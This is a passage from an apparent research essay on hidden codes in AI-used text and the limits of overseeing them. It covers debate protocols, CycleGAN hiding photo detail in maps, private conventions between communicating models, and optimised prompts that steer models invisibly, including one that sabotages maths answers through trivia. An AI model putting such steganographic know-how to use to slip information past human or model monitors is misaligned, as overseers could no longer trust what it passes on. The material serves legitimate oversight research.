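Training could more easily produce a code made of many weak signals. Suppose each of 10,000 passages contains one of two equivalent words, and the first word is used 51% of the time for one message and 49% for another. A model that counted these words across all the passages could identify the message about 98% of the time, while a person who knew the code but saw only ten passages would be right about 52% of the time. Training can build this code gradually because each passage contributes something on its own, and changing one passage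 has almost no effect.

### What debate can check

Debate is best at checking claims that don't depend on any single piece of evidence. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, measure this dependence with fractional block sensitivity. In their example, a debater argues that most papers in a field support an assumption, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If most papers don't support it, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed. An opponent who checks a random paper from the list therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false entry, and the sensitivity is 4.

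If the debater instead claims that all n statements in a set are true, one false statement refutes the claim, but checking one statement at random finds it only 1 time in n. The claim's sensitivity is n. The parity of n wording choices also has a sensitivity of n, since changing any one choice changes the parity.

Checking that everything in a library is true therefore takes a very large number of human judgements. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for any protocol that can only query human judgement, without examining how that judgement works. Checking a million separate statements directly and being right 95% of the time would take at least 900,000 human judgements. Their own protocol lets the opponent win by showing that a claim is too sensitive, so nobody could use it to defend a whole library.

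A debater could more easily defend the claim that most passages are sound, but some could still be bad. If 1,000 passages in a million contained a code, a random sample of 100 would include at least one only about 10% of the time, and the judge would still have to recognise the code.

An opponent that already knows where the fault is can point to it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge may then need to inspect very little. To establish whether a count is odd or even, one debater writes down the parity of the running count after each passage, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For a million wording choices, their bound on what the judge must inspect is about 25 bits. A judge can therefore settle a dispute about a message spread across a whole library by seeing a tiny part of it.

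The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows which function they are arguing about. In a coded library, someone would first have to suggest that particular words form a message. The judge would also need evidence from outside the text that the model reading the library responds to those words.

Debaters may also know that something is wrong without being able to find it. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two large primes is not prime, but a debater can still claim that each range of smaller numbers contains no factor, and refuting this requires factoring the number. Similarly, a coded library could make the reader far more accurate than the library's stated claims can explain, while neither debater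 could say which passages were responsible.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the opponent assigns probabilities to the parts of an argument and no longer has to find the fault. The first debater has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If one of 1,000 similar claims is false and nobody can tell which, the opponent gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and the first debater can gain little by challenging that figure. The method rejects arguments whose conclusions depend on small changes in these probabilities, even if the arguments are correct. It would therefore reject the claim that everything in a library is true, whether the library was sound or coded.

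Experiments with human judges moderately support debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments on scientific and technological discoveries, with 507 participants. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which debate had the highest success rate of four forms of oversight, although all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Judging a scientific claim is also easier than finding a hidden code, because the judge knows what the dispute is about.

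### Consulting every part, or keeping the text short

One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that the models helping people use the library would have to generalize from D to D*, which the scheme was meant to avoid. Christiano replied that storing the library in M_z might not create this problem, because calculating the prior score can involve consulting every word. If some part mattered only for D*, the model computing the score would have an incentive to find it and show that z was needlessly complex. No person has to read the whole library, because each part can be consulted somewhere in the enormous tree of smaller questions that amplification or debate implies.

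This is a good reason to expect that every passage would be checked, but it is less protection against hidden content. In the parity example, the calculation could check all three passages and find nothing wrong with any of them. Using "big" instead of "large" would not make the library more complex either. The calculation would have to test whether the three wordings together affect the reader.

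Christiano also became less optimistic about compressing so much text into a model. He turned to the case in which people have plenty of time to study z in detail, even if it is as large as a network. If he could solve that case, he expected the extension to people with limited time to be straightforward.

Limiting research to texts that people can read in full removes the problem of fragments and makes experiments much easier, and even a short text has ample room for hidden content. Failure on short texts would be informative, since a code that people overlook in ten pages would be no easier to find in a library. Success would be weaker evidence about libraries, because a method that relied on people comparing whole texts would not work on texts they cannot finish.

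### When the text becomes a network

About a year after proposing the scheme, Christiano wrote that z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights" to compete with a neural network. The weights are a compressed record of what the network learned from D, so he expected z to be about the same size. Irving similarly considered "z-is-weights" a likely endpoint. The network would then produce statements only when someone asked, rather than store a list of them.

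If they are right, the method's safety depends on whether people can understand what the weights represent. Barnes compared this to microscope AI, a proposal in which researchers study what a network has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without running the network to make decisions.

Barnes's alternative to plain text was a neural network with written annotations. For example, neuron 327 might be labeled as indicating dog ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. The search would adjust the weights and notes together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that helps them predict D.

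Annotations allow people to leave some steps unexplained. Barnes imagined a blind person labelling photographs, who would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel if they had only a text. If they had an annotated network, they could check whether its detectors for floppy ears, a tail and a fluffy coat had responded, and use that to choose a label.

The arrangement works only if the notes are accurate. In the interview, Barnes argued that the search would tend to remove false notes, because people would label dogs badly if a detector labelled "pointy ears" responded to boats. But this argument covers only errors that reduce accuracy on D, and labelling a snow detector as a husky detector does not reduce that accuracy.

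Such a label can do more harm than the word "big" in the dog guide. People who overlooked the code in the guide still labelled 90% of D* correctly by following its visible advice. But people using the annotated network rely on its detectors, so anyone who followed the mislabelled one would be right only half the time. They would make this error on the new questions themselves, even if no stand-in reader misread anything.

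Barnes relied on people to notice when a husky detector ignored the dog's features, but a partly false annotation could pass this test. Suppose a unit labelled "fluffy coat" responds to fluffy coats but also to snow. The husky detector would appear to use the right features. To find the mistake, someone would have to examine the units that feed the coat detector, and perhaps the units below those. In a network with millions of units, people could again inspect only a small part at a time. Barnes left open what kind of annotations would let a person understand such a computation well enough to judge whether it was plausible.

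## Image translators and communicating agents that hid information

Researchers found hidden content in trained networks three years before Christiano proposed imitative generalization, first in a system that turned photographs into maps and later in pairs of models that sent each other messages in English. Developers had rewarded one network for producing images or sentences that a second network could use. The networks developed signals that people did not notice or could not interpret, although nobody had trained them to hide anything.

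### A map that contained the photograph

CycleGAN turns one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras. Zhu, Park and colleagues introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) for cases where developers have two collections of images but no matched pairs. In one task, it learned to convert aerial photographs into street maps and back without being told which map belonged to which photo.

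A network F turns a photo x into a map F(x), and a network G turns a map y into a photo G(y). Two kinds of loss train them together. The adversarial loss rewards ordinary appearance. It uses a third network D, the discriminator, which learns to tell real maps from generated ones by maximising

E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(F(x)))].

Here D(y) is the probability D assigns to y being a real map, and E is an average over images. F learns to minimize the same quantity, which requires producing maps that D classifies as real. A second discriminator plays the same role for photos.

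This loss does not require a map to show the right place, since F could turn a photo of a harbour into a convincing map of a suburb. The cycle-consistency loss is meant to prevent that:

E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁.

The first term of the loss measures the difference, pixel by pixel, between a photo and the copy G rebuilds from the generated map. The second does the same for maps. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. They described the loop as a kind of autoencoder, a system that converts its input into another form and then rebuilds it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a similar loop, with English text in place of the map, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

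The two losses conflict because a street map leaves out most of what a photo shows. Photos with different trees and roof colours can share one map, so G cannot recover those details from an ordinary map. The cycle loss still penalises every detail it misses. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless noticed that the rebuilt photos were often close to the originals. The maps also looked fairly convincing. People shown a real map beside a generated one picked the generated one as real 23% of the time, compared with less than 3% for each of four rival methods.

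Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, explained how both could happen. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photos and 1,000 maps, then gave it new photos. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, yet when G turned the map back into a photo, it put the dots exactly where they had been. Increasing the local contrast of a generated map revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked blank.

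To test whether G was using this texture, the researchers added random noise to the maps for 50 photos and measured how much the rebuilt photos changed. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photos almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had much less effect, which suggests that most of the information was in faint, fine detail. Saving a map as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

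Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a grass field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Each change extended far beyond the tree's position, although G could still draw the tree without the distant pixels. Adding the same change to a map of a different area did not reliably produce a tree. The code therefore depended on its surroundings, so a texture decoded on one map might not mean the same thing on another.

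In a further test, Chu and colleagues started with an arbitrary map and adjusted its pixels until G produced a photo they had chosen. The change needed was too faint to see, and it shrank as CycleGAN's training continued. G was therefore becoming more sensitive to faint signals while F was learning to produce them. The researchers described G as cooperating in an adversarial attack on itself.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found the effect in three translation methods that used a cycle loss, not only in CycleGAN. In one example, CycleGAN converted a video-game scene into a map of labelled regions and mislabelled a car as building and tree, but still rebuilt the car from that map. Hidden signals also appeared when the task was to replace one animated actor with another in the same pose. Each image in that task has exactly one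 counterpart, so missing information cannot be the only cause.

The researchers measured the hiding by replacing every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps, which removes faint texture, and recording how much the reconstruction error rose. For aerial photos, it rose by 21.8. Adding noise to the maps during training reduced the rise to 12.3. A second defence, which trained another discriminator to distinguish a photo from its reconstruction when given both, reduced it to 7.5. Both defences slightly improved the accuracy of the visible maps, from 23.3% to about 24%. On the video-game scenes, noise worked better than the extra discriminator, which still let the system hide road markings. Both defences left some hidden information in the maps.

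### Drift in an intermediate language

An image has far more room for imperceptible changes than a sentence does, so CycleGAN alone is weak evidence about prose. Closer evidence comes from language drift, in which models that start with human language gradually change how they use it while being trained to succeed at a task. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used translation for their experiment because they could check the messages against correct English.

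Their first model translated French into English, and their second translated that English into German. Both had already learned translation from transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained them together on about 30,000 captioned images, using the French and German captions and keeping the English ones for evaluation. The second model learned to give the correct German a high probability, and the first received the logarithm of that probability as its reward, whether or not the message between them remained English.

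The results below are BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The language model in the last two rows learned from general text.

| Training | French to English | French to German through English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
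| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by about 8 points. The second model could gain 6 of those points on its own by adapting to captions, so changing the English added only about 2.

Some English captions still carried information that their words no longer expressed. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model left out the man and repeated the word "table" seven times, but the German translation still mentioned a man. Another model wrote "punk" where the reference said "child" in 15 of 35 captions. No training example had connected the two words, so the models must have developed this private convention during joint training.

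Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. The first encouraged fluent English by adding to the reward the probability that a language model gave each message. But a message could be fluent and still have the wrong meaning. In their example, a message about two elephants and a lion could become "democracy is a political system". The second remedy used a model trained to match pictures with human captions, and rewarded messages that let it identify the right picture.

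Messages trained with both remedies were closer to the correct English than messages trained with the language model alone, although the language model assigned them slightly lower probability. When the language model was trained on image captions, the combined English score reached 26.24, almost as high as before joint training. The researchers saw no substitutions like "punk" when they used both remedies.

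The remedies also improved the German translations. Training without constraints had produced a private language that worked less well than English, so better translation did not require drift. An optimiser can produce a code even when a readable message would serve the task better.

Most of this drift would be easy to spot, because "table table table" does not read like ordinary prose. The experiment shows that a shared reward can detach words from their meanings, but not that the result can pass as normal text.

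### True sentences with private meanings

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested that possibility more directly. In their game, a speaker model saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener model tried to identify that scene from the description. Both received a reward when the listener succeeded. The researchers then gave the same descriptions to people.

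Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three kinds of drift. In structural drift, messages stop being fluent or grammatical. In semantic drift, words stop fitting what they describe, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a message means something different to the listener than it does to a person. Researchers can measure the first two with language models, but they need people to measure the third. As a rough measure of pragmatic drift, the team compared the listener's success with human success.

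The table gives their results for difficult pairs of scenes. Guessing would be right half the time.

| How the speaker learned | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only, without English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then game reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for drift | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
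| Reranking, product of experts | 92% | 81% |
| Reranking, noisy channel | 83% | 86% |

They addressed this by training a captioning model on human captions, freezing it, and reranking its output. The model proposes 20 captions, and a separate component learns from the game reward which one to send. The product-of-experts version scores each caption directly, while the noisy-channel version estimates which scene a listener would choose after reading it. In both versions, the reward affects which caption the speaker selects but cannot change how the captioning model writes.

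A model can convey a private meaning just by choosing which message to send, even if it writes none of them. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this by replacing the model's proposals with captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When only the selecting component learned from the reward, the listener model was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When both models' image-processing networks also learned from the reward, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

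In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess which one it meant, but the listener chose correctly. The researchers suggested that the sentence had come to mean something more specific, for example that the hat was yellow or that the target image was darker.

Each scene had up to five captions, so the choice among them could carry about 2.3 bits, and identifying one of two scenes takes only one bit. The average effect was modest, and the listener may have improved partly by getting better at recognising the scenes. But better recognition cannot explain the hat example, because the sentence did not distinguish the scenes. Checking each caption for fluency and truth would not have revealed the convention.

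Other researchers looked for ways to keep the reward from changing the language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes a method that starts with a model trained on human data, then alternates between training for the task and training by imitation. Supervised self-play, an alternative, trains on human text and the task at the same time. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that self-play could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning produced models that assigned human text a lower probability. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

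### Comparison with a background text

In each experiment, part of the objective rewards information that a reader can recover. CycleGAN's cycle loss rewards a map from which G can rebuild the photo, and the language experiments reward messages that lead to the right German sentence or scene. In imitative generalization, the corresponding part is the sum of log f(y | x, z).

Another part rewards output that looks ordinary. CycleGAN uses a discriminator for this, Lee and colleagues used a language model, and reranking restricts the speaker to plausible captions. The human prior score has a similar role and, like these checks, can miss a private meaning.

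A background text has much less room than the maps to record details of each example. Every photo has its own map, and a map of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 places for faint changes, whereas one background text has to serve every question in D. Hidden content in the text is therefore more likely to trigger a general rule, as "big" did in the dog-breed guide.

CycleGAN could also learn to hide information more easily, because its training could calculate how a small change to any pixel of the map would affect the rebuilt photo. Text does not allow this calculation. The two language experiments instead used reinforcement learning, which tries out messages and makes the successful ones more likely, and private conventions still developed. Having to learn by trial and error may slow the development of a code in text, but it does not rule one out.

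The comparison with Christiano's scheme is weakest in how the reader is trained. G, the German translator and the jointly trained listener all learned from the correct output, so they improved whenever they decoded a signal. In Christiano's scheme, the reader f learns from human judgements. People who read "Mike has a hat" would be divided between the two scenes, and a reader trained to match them should be equally uncertain. The experiments are therefore direct evidence about a stand-in reader that developers have tuned on true labels, but much weaker evidence about one that learns only from people.

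Lazaridou and colleagues came closer to Christiano's arrangement when they trained speakers with a listener that stayed fixed. This listener had already learned from human captions chosen to distinguish the two scenes. Given messages from the product-of-experts speaker, the listener was right 93% of the time and people were right 86% of the time. When the same kind of speaker had trained with a changing listener, the fixed listener and people both scored 81%, so training with the fixed listener raised that listener's score by 12 points and the human score by 5.

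On human captions chosen by a simple rule to distinguish the scenes, the fixed listener was 82% accurate and people were 87% accurate. The listener's later lead over people suggests that the speaker had learned to select captions that suited this particular listener. A search over background texts could exploit a stand-in reader's errors in the same way. The speaker and listener also used the same pretrained image network, so they may have shared some of its errors. The noisy-channel speaker produced almost no gap, with 88% for the fixed listener and 87% for people. Fixing the listener prevented the two models from adapting to each other, but how much of the listener's improvement carried over to people still depended on how the speaker chose its words.

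## Prompts optimised for a language model

Prompt optimisation is a search for instructions that make a language model perform a task well while its weights stay fixed. It closely resembles the search for a background text. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, define the goal as the prompt p that minimises

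Σ ℓ(f(x; θ, p), y), with the sum running over the labelled examples.

Here θ stands for the fixed weights and ℓ measures the error in the model's answer. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, the best prompt maximises the data term in Christiano's objective.

Most prompt optimisers leave out the human prior score, so no person judges whether the text is plausible. An ordinary language model reads the text, and it has not been trained to draw the conclusions a person would. Its behaviour is relevant because anyone building Christiano's scheme today would probably start from such a model. The model's weights are fixed, so it cannot learn a code during the search, and any hidden content has to rely on associations it already has.

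### Learned vectors and their nearest words

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. Developers can train a sequence of these vectors directly instead of choosing words. To interpret the result, they often look up the token whose embedding is nearest to each vector.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether those words describe what the learned vectors do. They chose a text t that had nothing to do with the task and trained the vectors p to minimise

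ℓ(p; D) + γ‖p − e(t)‖² / L.

The first term is the loss on the task. The second pulls the vectors towards e(t), the embeddings of the chosen text. L is the text's length, and γ, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull. The team used 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences as the chosen texts. The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with it | Overlap with the chosen text |
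|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The vectors' accuracy fell by a relative 1.4% on average, and their nearest words matched the unrelated text almost completely. One set of vectors sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest words spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Vectors trained to match a true description of the task did no better, with an average loss of 1.6%. The loss was smaller in larger models. On the two-class film reviews, it was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest.

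Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors that lie close together. The model receives only the vectors, so anyone who typed in the nearest words would supply those words' ordinary embeddings instead and lose most of the benefit. The words therefore misdescribe the vectors and have no hidden content of their own.

The result does apply to the library version of Christiano's scheme, where f uses the numbers behind the text. The text could then be as uninformative as the nearest words were here. Khashabi and colleagues discussed an objective that multiplies the probability of the data given the vectors by the probability of the vectors' nearest words as readable language. Its logarithm is a sum with the same form as Christiano's. They warned that the objective's best solutions could be degenerate, pairing vectors that do the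 task with readable text about something else.

### Garbled equivalents of ordinary prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched over actual text. They took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each. For each prompt, they looked for a different text p that maximised Σ log P(dᵢ | p), where the dᵢ are the responses. This objective is again the data term without a prior. The search started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt. At each step, it used Vicuna's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tried some of them and kept the best.

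The results were mostly gibberish. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search produced a string in which only "aerate soil" is recognisable among fragments of other words. GPT-4's guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which a person would find closer to the original. But the string reproduced the model's behaviour much better, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.7 against 19.4 for the guess. The optimised strings beat GPT-4's guesses in 92% of comparisons.

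To test whether the recognisable words alone produced the effect, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the model's output more in the garbled prompts than in the ordinary ones, so the meaningless fragments contributed to the effect.

The strings also worked on models that were not used in the search. GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B itself got the top rating for 71 of the 100 strings, Google's Gemini Pro for 75 and GPT-4 for 62. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest count of the 14 models, at 36. In a separate test with models of different sizes from one family, strings found on large models worked well on small ones, but transfer from small to large was weaker.

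Later studies examined what the strings contain and how models process them. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that they consist mainly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and that a small set of internal activations separates them from natural text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) argues that models recover grammatical structure from such strings. Both could be true, since a model may process a string in an unusual way and still reach a familiar interpretation. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier evidence that garbled and natural prompts often take different paths through a model's layers.

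In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) attribute the gibberish to the lack of a prior over prompts. They add log P(q), the log-probability that a language model assigns to the prompt q, to the log-probability of the desired answer. Their sampler produced mostly readable questions for 371 known answers, though the model's confidence in the answers was slightly lower than with the original questions. Melamed and colleagues had tried a similar fluency term, which made their prompts more readable but less faithful to the original behaviour.

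A person would immediately reject a garbled string, so it could not serve as background text with hidden content. A fluency prior removes that warning sign but does not make people and models agree on what the text implies. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the new sampler found a question about the most professional racing driver of the current century. The question is readable and the model gives the desired answer, but nothing in the question identifies Vettel. Christiano's prior score measures whether people believe a text, whereas P(q) measures only how ordinary its wording is.

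### Fluent prompts about something else

In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for fluent prompts irrelevant to the task. One model wrote 24 prompts about subjects such as rituals, sealed rooms and night watches, and a filter discarded any that contained words related to the task. The researchers tested the rest on labelled questions, had the writing model vary the best five, and repeated this three times. The prompts still included an instruction to answer the question directly and in a fixed format.

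With the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, the irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% over seven sets of questions. PromptWizard, an optimiser that is allowed to describe the task, averaged 68.0%, and the best general-purpose prompt averaged 60.1%. But on OLMo-3-7B, the irrelevant prompts scored 57.8%, slightly below PromptWizard's 58.1%.

The team also searched for prompts that made models answer incorrectly, or choose option A whatever the question. As a control, they had the generator write prompts made mostly of invented tokens, with just enough English to specify the format. The table shows the share of Qwen3.5-27B's answers that met each goal on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

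| Goal | Plain wording | Irrelevant prompt | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Incorrect answer | 71.1% | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| Option A | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

For correct answers, "plain wording" is the best of the general-purpose prompts. In the other rows it is a direct command.

Gibberish raised accuracy as much as the stories did, so the stories' content cannot explain that gain. The form of the prompt, including its instructions about how to answer, may account for much of it. Gibberish did not steer the model to option A, which suggests that the readable words mattered for that goal. The generator's instructions suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path", from which a careful person who knew that the questions were multiple choice might have guessed the purpose.

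A reviewer checking such a prompt for false claims would find none, because it makes no claims about the task. The search scored only about a hundred candidates, far fewer than a search over background texts would need. A reader trained on people's judgements should ignore these prompts, as people presumably would, but an ordinary language model in the same role might not.

### Prompts that a model writes and revises

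Other optimisers have a language model examine mistakes and propose readable corrections. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used example.

1. The system runs with its current prompt on a few training tasks and records the reasoning, the answers and any feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
2. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
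3. The new prompt runs on the same tasks. If its score is higher, it joins a pool of candidates and runs on a larger validation set.
4. The next round starts from a candidate that has the best score on at least one validation example, which keeps several different approaches alive.

On six sets of tasks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2 and that of Qwen3-8B from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, raised Qwen3-8B's average to only 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that often adds worked examples.

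Lesort and colleagues compared six optimisers on chess puzzles, starting from a one-sentence instruction. The best prompts from one optimiser, GEPA, averaged between 2,100 and 3,600 characters, depending on the model, and were mostly advice on chess and formatting. Another, SIMBA, produced the largest improvement, raising Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 33.9%. Its prompts averaged only 930 characters, about 78% of them in worked examples.

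Some systems keep adding lessons to a written playbook. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a model attempts tasks, another step uses the correct answers to extract lessons, and a curator adds only those that the playbook lacks. *RIZZ* (2026) explains that this design is meant to prevent context collapse, in which repeated rewriting removes useful detail. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) revises its strategy notes after every game. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an industrial version for research on recommender systems, where agents begin each session by reading a file of proven methods and past errors.

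These playbooks are the nearest working equivalent of z. They condense labelled experience into text that a model uses on new questions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists interpretability as an advantage, because experience is stored "in natural language rather than opaque weights". But natural language makes the stored experience interpretable only if models use the language as people understand it.

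Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it looked for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's scores, while requiring it to keep all the information needed for the task. The resulting prompt contained remarks about honey never spoiling and the length of the Nile. It cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

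The original prompt contained the same placeholder but did not cause the failure, so the researchers attributed it to the trivia and the strict format rule acting together. A person would have ignored the trivia and written down an answer. The prompt therefore contained hidden content even though every sentence was readable. GEPA found it because the score rewarded failure, so the result does not show how often an ordinary search for better scores would select something similar.

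### Whether meaning explains the gains

Many optimised prompts contain advice that would also help a person. One GEPA prompt is for a system that answers questions by searching documents. If a summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the prompt instructs the system to search for the region next. *GFlowPO* (2026) similarly reports that its optimiser spells out rules that the hand-written prompts left implicit.

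*Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026), a study of a Finnish archive, started with instructions that human annotators had already refined. Two language models wrote 20 revised versions, and only 7 improved results on new items, by about 4 points on average. This is indirect evidence that the model mostly needed clear meaning, because the refined instructions would then have left little to gain. But 20 attempts, each informed by errors on 20 items, could easily miss gains that depend on exact wording.

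Rewording an optimised prompt would test the point more directly. If the prompt keeps its advantage after rewording, the original wording carried little hidden content. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) finds that small changes of vocabulary can shift results sharply, but also that prompts with better average performance are more stable when their style changes. This stability is consistent with good prompts working mainly through meaning, but also with some tasks being easy enough for almost any wording to succeed.

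*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) comes close to the right test, which is to reword the prompts an optimiser produces. It instead reworded the instructions to the model that writes the prompts. Its optimiser, GRACE, had an average score of 94.1 with the original instructions and between 93.9 and 94.1 with the reworded ones, which shows that it is robust to this change. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) relates performance to surface features such as word count and the frequency of words like "first" and "then". These correlations cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning, because longer prompts usually also contain more information.

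None of these studies reports giving an optimised prompt to people and measuring whether their answers improve as the model's do. The experiment would need tasks that people find hard without instructions, because someone who already knows to search for the wider region would not improve when told to, and this would not be evidence of hidden content. Without such a test, the argument that readable prompts work through their meaning depends on how sensible they look.

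### Transfer to another model

Researchers more often test an optimised prompt on a model that was not used in the search. This can reveal a meaning specific to one model. If "big" activates the snow rule only because of an accident in one model's weights, an unrelated model should process it as "large", and the prompt's advantage should disappear.

Prompts optimised with GEPA transferred well to another model. Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3-8B both to write the prompts and to carry them out, so the prompts could easily have come to rely on conventions specific to that model. They then gave the finished prompts to GPT-4.1 Mini, from a different developer. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points it gained from prompts optimised for it directly. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on quirks of Qwen3-8B.

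*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prompts for questions about images. Prompts developed on three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than one that a rival optimiser had tuned directly on the receiving model. The researchers took this as evidence against "target-specific quirks". Swapping the model that reads the descriptions serves a similar purpose in autoencoders that use text.

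Results elsewhere are mixed. Of the 49 prompt transfers between models in the chess study, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt selected for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had gained most from optimisation, lowered accuracy in five of the seven other models. A prompt from a much weaker system, Jev 1.13, raised accuracy in all seven others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged optimised prompts among 11 models and found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

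If a prompt optimised for one model fails to help another, that is poor evidence that it contains a hidden code, since prompts often correct one model's particular mistakes. In the chess study, some models frequently gave illegal moves, partly because of bad formatting, while others almost never did. Formatting advice could help the models that made these mistakes and only distract the others. In *APO-DD* (2026), revised task instructions developed on a Qwen model nearly always helped a Gemma model, but revised instructions for a chat format often made it perform worse than it had with the starting prompt.

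Length may also affect transfer. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples down to the minimum that each of six models needed. The shortened text from one Qwen model worked on none of the other five, whereas examples of about 90 and 153 tokens from two other models reached at least 90% accuracy on average. A very short text may depend more on how a particular model fills in what is missing, without containing anything a person would call a code.

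A prompt can work on several language models and still be unreadable to people. Melamed and colleagues used Vicuna-7B to find garbled strings that also worked on models from several other companies, but no person could have followed most of these strings. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they can share associations that people lack. If many models associate an "arctic" coat with snow, a dog guide that uses the word could cause the same error in all of them.

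Batorski and colleagues concluded that irrelevant prompts generally transfer poorly, but the worst failures in their results came when a prompt was used for a different kind of question. When prompts found on OLMo-3-7B were used with two smaller models for the same mathematical or medical questions, accuracy in five of six cases was within about 5 points of what those models achieved with irrelevant prompts found on them. In the sixth case, it was 15 points lower. Some of the effect may therefore be common to different models, even though the prompts are unrelated to the task.

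Shared habits also limit the steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues proposed. The gap is how much more the receiver gains from a text than the sentinel, a trusted reader that does not know the code. If the sentinel is an unrelated language model, which seems a natural choice, it may share the receiver's non-human habit. Both would then gain equally from the text, the gap would be zero, and the measure would miss a signal that no person had noticed.

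## Training data that passes traits between related models

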